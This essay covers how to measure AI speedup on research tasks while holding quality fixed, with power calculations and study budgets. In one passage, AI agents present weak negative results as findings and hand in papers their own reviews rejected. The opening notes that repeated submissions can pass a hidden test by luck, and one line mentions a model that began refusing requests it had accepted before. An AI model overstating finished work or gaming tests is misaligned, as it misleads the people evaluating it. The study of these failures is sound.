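As with hidden tests, this finish line fails if the worker can try too often. Suppose the target is 82% accuracy on 1,000 hidden examples, and a model's true accuracy is 80%. The model would reach 82% by luck on about 6% of such tests, so a person who submits one model will rarely pass undeservedly. If an AI agent submits 20 equally good models and their errors are independent, there is about a 71% chance that at least one passes. The agent would then seem to have finished quickly, even though its model is no better than the person's.

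A second hidden dataset largely solves this. Workers can check their progress on the first a limited number of times. Timing stops only when a model they declare final also passes on the second. If the model fails, they shouldn't learn their score on the second, or it will gradually become a practice set too.

A good score reflects only what the researchers chose to measure. A worker might reach the target score with a model too slow to use, or without learning which of five changes raised the score. If the experiment was meant to test whether a particular method works, the standard must also require a comparison that isolates that method.

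### Expert review of a complete paper

No single score can settle whether a paper answers its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), human experts judged whether the questions had been answered. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computers for experiments. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

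The agents did all the engineering without help and handed in complete papers. The reviewers rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Their complaints included poorly justified choices of data and experiments, and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, some artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

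The speedup in these projects depends on the stopping rule. If the original work took three months and the clock stops when the agent delivers a complete paper, an agent that takes six days is about 15 times as fast. If the paper has to satisfy the reviewers, the agent never finished, and no speedup can be calculated. The same is true even if the paper only has to follow the conference's formal rules, because both papers broke them.

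The agents had good reason to know their work wasn't ready. They had sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and stopped with hours left and more than half the money unspent. Researchers who let the worker decide when a paper is finished would have counted these papers as finished.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both risks but consider the papers clearly poor. The study covered only two questions, with one reviewer's verdict on each, which is too few to give a reliable failure rate, and newer models may do better. Blinding would reduce the bias, but the original authors would still recognise an approach that wasn't theirs.

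Without such a review, a complete draft is almost no evidence that the research is finished. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to produce a paper with AI tools. Observers logged 33 uses of AI but recorded what the team did with the result in only six. They may have missed decisions that people made privately, but two teams said they had pushed ahead instead of checking the quality of the work. An automated system also wrote a complete draft on the same problem, which nobody evaluated during the session. No one scored any of the papers independently, so the exercise can't show which way of working was faster at a given quality.

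### Experts who disagree

Expert review is an unreliable way to decide when research work is finished, even when the experts are blinded. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again.

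If timing stopped at acceptance, a paper with a 50% chance each time would need two submissions on average. The months between submissions would add the same delay to both arms and pull the speedup towards 1, as code reviewers' mistakes do on a smaller scale. A better method is to stop timing at submission and have a panel score every paper once. Researchers can then report the scores next to the times, or ask the panel how much more work each paper needs.

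Using more reviewers makes the scores steadier. About half the variation in NeurIPS review scores reflected the reviewers' subjective views. If those views are independent across reviewers, averaging four scores would reduce the subjective part to a fifth of the variation. Averaging wouldn't correct for a preference that all four share, such as a liking for fluent prose, which AI produces easily.

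A detailed rubric can also improve agreement. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, three reviewers judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal reasoning was credible and whether the text matched the results. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers can agree on those questions more easily than on whether a finding is important, but a paper can meet all three criteria and still be uninteresting.

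### Results whose value shows later

Some faults become apparent only after other people have used a result. Kubota and colleagues mention a set of gene-expression patterns that doctors hoped would guide cancer treatment. Other researchers reconstructed the analysis and found mislabelled and misaligned samples, which invalidated key conclusions and in some cases put patients at risk. A panel that read only the original papers could easily have missed these errors.

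A study can follow up research outputs as it would merged code, by recording corrections, failed reproductions and the hours that other people lose. But a paper may go unused for years, and a lack of corrections can mean that nobody has looked. A practical substitute is to have an independent analyst redo a random sample of results from each arm, using the raw data. That would catch the economist's duplicated rows within days, but it wouldn't show whether the research question was worth asking.

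### When AI changes the question

A timed comparison assumes that people in both arms are trying to answer the same question, but in research the question often changes along the way. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a method works on hospital records in general, and the AI-assisted version of the project ends up testing it on 200 invented records. Both versions produce a paper on the method, but the AI-assisted one answers an easier question.

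Before assigning a project to an arm, researchers can guard against this by writing down the question and the evidence that would settle it. The hospital study might require data from at least three hospitals and a comparison with the method doctors use now. A project that doesn't meet this standard counts as unfinished, even if the paper is polished. A negative result should count as finished if it rests on the required evidence, because otherwise the standard would reward people for getting positive results.

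A study that fixes the question can miss a possible benefit of AI. Sometimes the best decision in a project is to abandon the original question, and AI may help people reach that point sooner by speeding up a first trial. A study with a fixed question would record such a project as a failure or force the researcher to continue it. A separate study could measure this benefit by giving people a broad topic and a fixed period, then having blinded experts rate both the questions they chose and the answers they reached. It would show whether people did more valuable research with AI, but it wouldn't produce a speedup estimate, because participants with and without AI would no longer be doing the same task.

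## What quality controls cost in variance, sample size and money

Researchers who hold quality fixed have to pay for reviewers, repairs and follow-up, and these steps can also make the measured times more variable. On a fixed budget, they may have to time fewer tasks and accept a wider confidence interval around the speedup. How much wider depends partly on how variable the times were before the quality controls were added.

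### Statistical power and the residual spread

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real difference. Suppose AI doubles the speed of a company's research tasks, and the company wants to know whether the speedup is above 1.5. By bad luck, the AI arm could get tasks that take longer for unrelated reasons, so that the study's 95% confidence interval includes 1.5. A study with 80% power would rule out 1.5 in four out of five repetitions.

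Power depends on the number of tasks and on the residual spread, which is the standard deviation of log completion time left after accounting for the arm and the forecast difficulty. METR's early-2025 result gives a way to estimate it. METR reports that AI added 19% to the time, with an interval from 2% to 39%. A 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so in log time

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\ln 1.39 - \ln 1.02}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.079.$$

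The standard error of a difference between two arms is the residual spread $\sigma$ times $\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of tasks. With 136 tasks in one arm and 110 in the other,

$$\sigma = \frac{0.079}{\sqrt{1/136 + 1/110}} \approx 0.62.$$

Task times vary a lot around the regression's predictions. If it predicts an hour, there is only about a two-thirds chance that the task takes between 32 and 111 minutes.

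### How many tasks a study needs

For two arms of equal size, the number of tasks needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2},$$

where 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect in log time. To tell a true speedup of 2 from a threshold of 1.5, $\delta$ is $\ln(2/1.5)$, or 0.288, and the study needs about 72 tasks per arm. Even then, its estimate has to come out above 1.83 before the interval excludes 1.5.

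Suppose quality control adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log time, which typically changes a task's total time by about a third. Variances of independent sources add, so the overall standard deviation rises from 0.62 to $\sqrt{0.62^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 0.69, and the study needs 89 tasks per arm, 24% more than without the added noise.

The distance from the threshold matters far more than the added noise.

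| Threshold to rule out when the true speedup is 2 | Tasks per arm | Tasks per arm with the added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 72 | 89 |
| 1.75 | 334 | 413 |
| 1.9 | 2,262 | 2,799 |

No one in this field could afford to run the study in the last row. A company whose speedup is that close to its threshold can't expect a timed study to show whether the speedup is above or below it.

A stricter test also needs more tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI's effects, because early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse their data. Using 0.005 would raise the 72 tasks to 122 and the 89 to 151. According to the same guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample. A study just large enough to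 detect the speedup would therefore reveal little about whether it differs between, say, bug fixes and new features.

Some researchers think formal power calculations suit uplift studies poorly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the rules for statistical power apply less strictly to a descriptive study, which is meant to show how people work with AI and where it helps them. That is reasonable when nobody has yet described the work. But a company deciding whether it has crossed a numerical threshold is testing a hypothesis, so it needs to know how often its study would give the wrong answer.

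### Tasks by the same developer

The formula treats every task as separate evidence, which is too optimistic when a few people do all the tasks. The statistician Ben Recht made this objection to METR's first trial in *are developers finally out of a job* (2025). He points out that its error bars are based on the assumptions that AI has the same effect on all 16 developers and that the unexplained part of each task's time is independent of the others. Developers chose the order of their tasks, so practice or tiredness could carry over from one to the next. Recht would have preferred METR to report only the means and standard deviations.

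If AI helps some developers more than others, a study of a few developers may happen to recruit those it helps most. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the AI effect between developers, in log time, and $K$ the number of developers, each with an equal share of tasks in both arms. The variance of the estimated effect is then

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{K}.$$

Adding tasks reduces only the first part. If $\tau$ is 0.2, a study with 16 developers needs 95 tasks per arm instead of 72. With four developers it needs about 1,400, and with three, no number of tasks is enough.

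A value of 0.2 may be high. In METR's late-2025 data, TFD estimated a 25% saving for the developer AI helped most, which is only about 0.2 above the average in log time. The method pulls extreme estimates towards the average, though, so the real differences could be larger. In METR's first trial, standard errors that allowed for correlation between a developer's tasks were similar to the ordinary ones, but resampling developers as well as tasks gave somewhat wider intervals. The second part of the formula also disappears if the study only measures how much AI helped the developers who took part.

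Assigning each developer to only one arm multiplies the number of tasks needed by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of tasks per developer and $\rho$ is the correlation between one developer's tasks. If a slow developer has tasks in both arms, the slowness largely cancels out, but if all the tasks are in one arm, it shifts that arm's average. With 16 tasks per developer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.5, so 72 tasks per arm become 180. The correlation may be smaller in practice, since Becker and colleagues found that differences between developers explained little once the analysis included forecasts.

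### Where quality control adds variance

Quality control can add steps that lengthen a task, and some of these steps occur largely by chance. In the earlier example, a reviewer accepts only 68% of sound work, and each round of changes takes 20 minutes. This adds 9.4 minutes to the average task, but most tasks take no longer, while about one in ten takes at least 40 minutes longer.

Those rounds also lowered the measured speedup from 2.0 to 1.86, closer to the threshold of 1.5, which can increase the required sample size more than the noise does. Even if the residual spread doesn't change, the study now needs 126 tasks per arm instead of 72.

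Differences between reviewers also affect the measured speedup. Suppose tasks take 120 minutes by hand and 60 with AI before review, and one reviewer's requests add 30 minutes to each task while another's add 10. If each reviews half the tasks in each arm, the measured speedup is 140/80, or 1.75. If the stricter reviewer handles all the AI-assisted work and the other handles the rest, it is 130/90, or 1.44. If they swap, it is 150/70, or 2.14.

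Rare large repairs are the hardest to deal with. Suppose a task takes 120 minutes without AI and 60 minutes with it, before repair. If 2% of AI-assisted outputs need 600 minutes of repair and the rest need none, the average repair time is 12 minutes and the quality-constant speedup is 120/72, or 1.67. In a study with 72 tasks per arm, there is a 23% chance that no output needs repair, which makes the measured speedup 2.0. There is a 17% chance that three or more need repair, and with exactly three the measured speedup is 1.41.

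A regression on log time understates the time these repairs add, because a task that takes eleven times as long raises the average log time much less than the average time. In this example the repairs add 20% to the AI arm's mean, but the regression would show an increase of only about 5%. Becker and colleagues note that their conversion from log time to a ratio of averages requires the unexplained variation to be unrelated to the arm. Researchers who expect large repairs in one arm should compare mean times directly and accept the wider confidence interval.

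Unfinished tasks reduce the sample size. In METR's first trial, developers completed 246 tasks, failed to do 13 others they had committed to, and deliberately dropped 24 more, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. The 37 unfinished tasks were 13% of the total. At that rate, a study that needs 144 finished tasks would need to assign about 166, and a stricter quality standard would probably raise the loss. Assigning extra tasks restores the sample size but doesn't remove the bias from dropping the hard ones.

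### Ways to reduce variance

Forecasts of difficulty are probably the cheapest remedy. In METR's first trial, developers' forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. A forecast with a correlation of 0.6 removes 0.6², or 36%, of the variance. If the correlation is similar in log time, the same study without forecasts would have needed about 112 tasks per arm instead of 72. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, the 80 extra tasks across both arms would cost about $24,000, whereas a forecast takes a developer a few minutes at most.

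If each reviewer judges the same share of tasks from both arms, differences in strictness between reviewers don't favour either arm. The analysis can then compare tasks judged by the same reviewer, which removes constant differences between reviewers from the residual variance.

Training graders together on practice outputs makes their grades more consistent. The guidelines for randomised trials suggest requiring an agreement score above 0.70, where the score is the share of the variance in grades that reflects real differences between outputs. At exactly 0.70, the variance is 43% higher than it would be with perfect graders. Averaging the grades of two such graders raises the score to about 0.82 but doubles the cost of grading.

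Narrower tasks also vary less. The published interval for the CORE-Bench trial, in which evaluators reproduced results from papers, implies a residual spread of at most about 0.5. With that spread, distinguishing a 2x speedup from a 1.5x speedup would take 48 tasks per arm. But results from narrow tasks apply only to that kind of work. Even within reproduction work, Nadgir and colleagues had too few sessions to check whether AI helped more in some fields than in others.

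### When quality control lowers variance

A quality standard can make total times less variable if people differ mainly in how careful they are. Suppose half the developers submit a rough fix after 30 minutes, the other half submit a finished one after 60, and every rough fix needs another 30 minutes of repair. Submission times are either 30 or 60 minutes, but every task takes 60 minutes in total, so applying the standard removes all the variation as well as the bias.

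In general, the variance of the total is

$$\text{Var}(T + r) = \text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(r) + 2\,\text{Cov}(T, r),$$

where $T$ is the working time until timing stops and $r$ is the repair time. The covariance is negative when quickly submitted outputs need more repair. If it is negative enough, below $-\text{Var}(r)/2$, adding repair time lowers the variance.

Difficulty pushes the covariance between task time and repair time in the opposite, positive direction, because hard tasks tend to take longer and leave more to repair. Forecasts remove part of this effect. Researchers can't easily tell in advance which effect will be larger, but a pilot of 20 or 30 tasks, with both times recorded, would give them a rough idea.

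### The bill for a study

METR's first trial is a useful basis for a budget. The first row of the table shows the cost of its tasks at the $150 an hour that METR paid. The other rows use the same figure as the assumed hourly rate for everyone who works on the outputs.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doing 246 tasks, two hours each | 492 | $73,800 |
| Independent review, 20 minutes per task | 82 | $12,300 |
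| Repairs after that review, 15 minutes per task | 61.5 | $9,225 |
| Checking for later faults, 10 minutes per task | 41 | $6,150 |
| Total | 676.5 | $101,475 |

Quality control adds 37.5% to the pay in this example, before counting any extra tasks needed to offset the noise it adds. The study that needed 72 tasks per arm had a pay bill of $43,200. With the added noise, it needs 89 tasks per arm, which cost $53,400 in pay and another $8,900 to review. The total rises by 44%, and slightly more than half of the increase pays for the extra tasks. The budget excludes the researchers' salaries and the time participants spend on calls and surveys.

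Cutting participants' pay can make recruitment harder. METR thinks its pay cut contributed to developers declining to take part in its second trial. Other researchers save money by recruiting people who charge less. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, one of whom had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

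Longer follow-up can leave a speedup estimate out of date by the time it is published. METR started its second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in early 2026, so another six months of follow-up would have pushed them to the second half of the year. If the speedup grew from 1.5 to 2 over those months, an estimate of 1.5 that was correct at the start would be off by 0.288 in log time by the end, nearly three times the standard error of a study with 72 tasks per arm.

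Paskov and colleagues also note that the longer a study runs, the greater the risk that the model changes partway through. One researcher told them that a model had started refusing requests it used to accept, and the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers can ask the AI company to keep one version available until the timed work ends, but the result then applies to a model that people may have stopped using. Repeating the study on the replacement would be expensive because it would mean recruiting new participants.

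### Grading a random part of the work

Researchers can save work by timing every task but measuring repair time on only a random sample. Similarly, when METR tested maintainers' consistency, the maintainers reviewed a random half of the human-written changes to save time. Reviewing all of them would have doubled the work and narrowed the range for the true acceptance rate from 54–80% to roughly 58–77%.

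If a study times $n$ tasks in one arm and grades a random $m$ of them, its estimate of the mean total time is the average working time over all $n$ plus the average repair time over the $m$. The variance of that estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(r)}{m} + \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(T, r)}{n}.$$

Suppose the AI arm has 100 tasks. Working time averages 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 40, and repair time averages 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 30, because most outputs need nothing and a few need a lot. The correlation between the two is 0.2, so the covariance is $0.2 \times 40 \times 30$, or 240. With 25 outputs graded, the variance is

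$$\frac{1600}{100} + \frac{900}{25} + \frac{480}{100} = 56.8,$$

and the standard error is 7.5 minutes. The costs below assume $150 to time each task and $50 to grade each output.

| Outputs graded | Standard error of the mean total time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 minutes | $15,500 |
| 25 | 7.5 minutes | $16,250 |
| 50 | 6.2 minutes | $17,500 |
| 100 | 5.5 minutes | $20,000 |

A team that has graded 25 outputs and has $1,250 left could grade another 25, which would lower the variance from 56.8 to 38.8. It could instead time about eight more tasks, but that would lower the variance only to 55.2. Grading is the better use of the money here because the uncertainty comes mostly from repair time.

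For a given budget, the best share of outputs to grade is

$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(r)}{\text{Var}(T) + 2\,\text{Cov}(T,r)} \times \frac{\text{cost of timing a task}}{\text{cost of grading an output}}},$$

or all of them if the formula gives more than 1. In this AI arm it gives 1.14, so the team should grade everything before it adds tasks.

The fraction of outputs worth grading can differ between the arms. Suppose tasks done by hand take an average of 120 minutes with a standard deviation of 80 and cost $300 each, and their repair times average 6 minutes with a standard deviation of 15. With the same correlation of 0.2, the formula gives a fraction of 0.44. If the study grades 44 of 100 outputs in this arm and all 100 in the AI arm, the speedup is 126/72, or 1.75, with an interval from 1.43 to 2.14. Grading the other 56 would cost $2,800 and change each end of the interval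 by less than 0.01.

The saving depends on choosing the outputs at random after people have submitted them. Someone who knows which outputs the study will grade may take more care over those, and a researcher who picks the suspicious ones will overestimate the average repair time.

Small samples also often miss rare faults. If 2% of outputs need a very large repair, a random sample of 25 will miss all of them 60% of the time. A quick check of every output, perhaps by an AI reviewer, can help. Suppose it flags 20 of the 100 outputs. The team then grades all 20, plus a random 20 of the other 80, and counts each output in the second group four times in the average. The AI reviewer's mistakes don't bias this estimate, because every output has a known chance of being graded.

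### A small bias or a wide interval

A team that can't afford both a large sample and good quality control has to decide which error it prefers. Statisticians often compare such options by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A team with $43,200 to spend on two-hour tasks can time 72 tasks per arm without quality control, which gives a standard error of 0.103 in log time. Reviewing each output for $50 reduces this to 61 tasks per arm, and if the review also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 0.124. The table gives the root mean squared error for each option, assuming that the review removes the bias completely.

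| Factor by which unequal quality inflates the speedup | Typical error without quality control | Typical error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no bias) | 0.103 | 0.124 |
| 1.05 | 0.114 | 0.124 |
| 1.10 | 0.140 | 0.124 |
| 1.20 | 0.209 | 0.124 |

The two options are equally good when the bias is about 7%. Below that, the team would do better to spend its whole budget on timing more tasks. Biases can easily be larger, as in the invented false alarm described earlier, where the bias was 43%. With four times the budget, the break-even point falls to about 3.5%, because a larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias. So large studies have the most to gain from quality control, and small ones may have good reason to skip it.

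When the true speedup is near a threshold, a team may care more about which side its estimate falls on than about the size of the error. Suppose the threshold is 1.5, the true quality-constant speedup is 1.4 and unequal quality inflates the measurement by 10%. The study without quality control will estimate a speedup above 1.5 about 60% of the time, compared with about 29% for the smaller study that controls quality. Quadrupling both budgets changes these chances to 70% and 13%.

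If the true speedup is 1.6, the same upward bias helps the study without quality control, which measures a speedup above 1.5 about 94% of the time, compared with 70% for the study with quality control. A company that considers missing a true speedup above 1.5 much worse than a false alarm would still do better to remove the bias and act at a lower measured speedup, say 1.3. It can choose that margin in advance, whereas the size and even the direction of an unmeasured bias can change with the next model.
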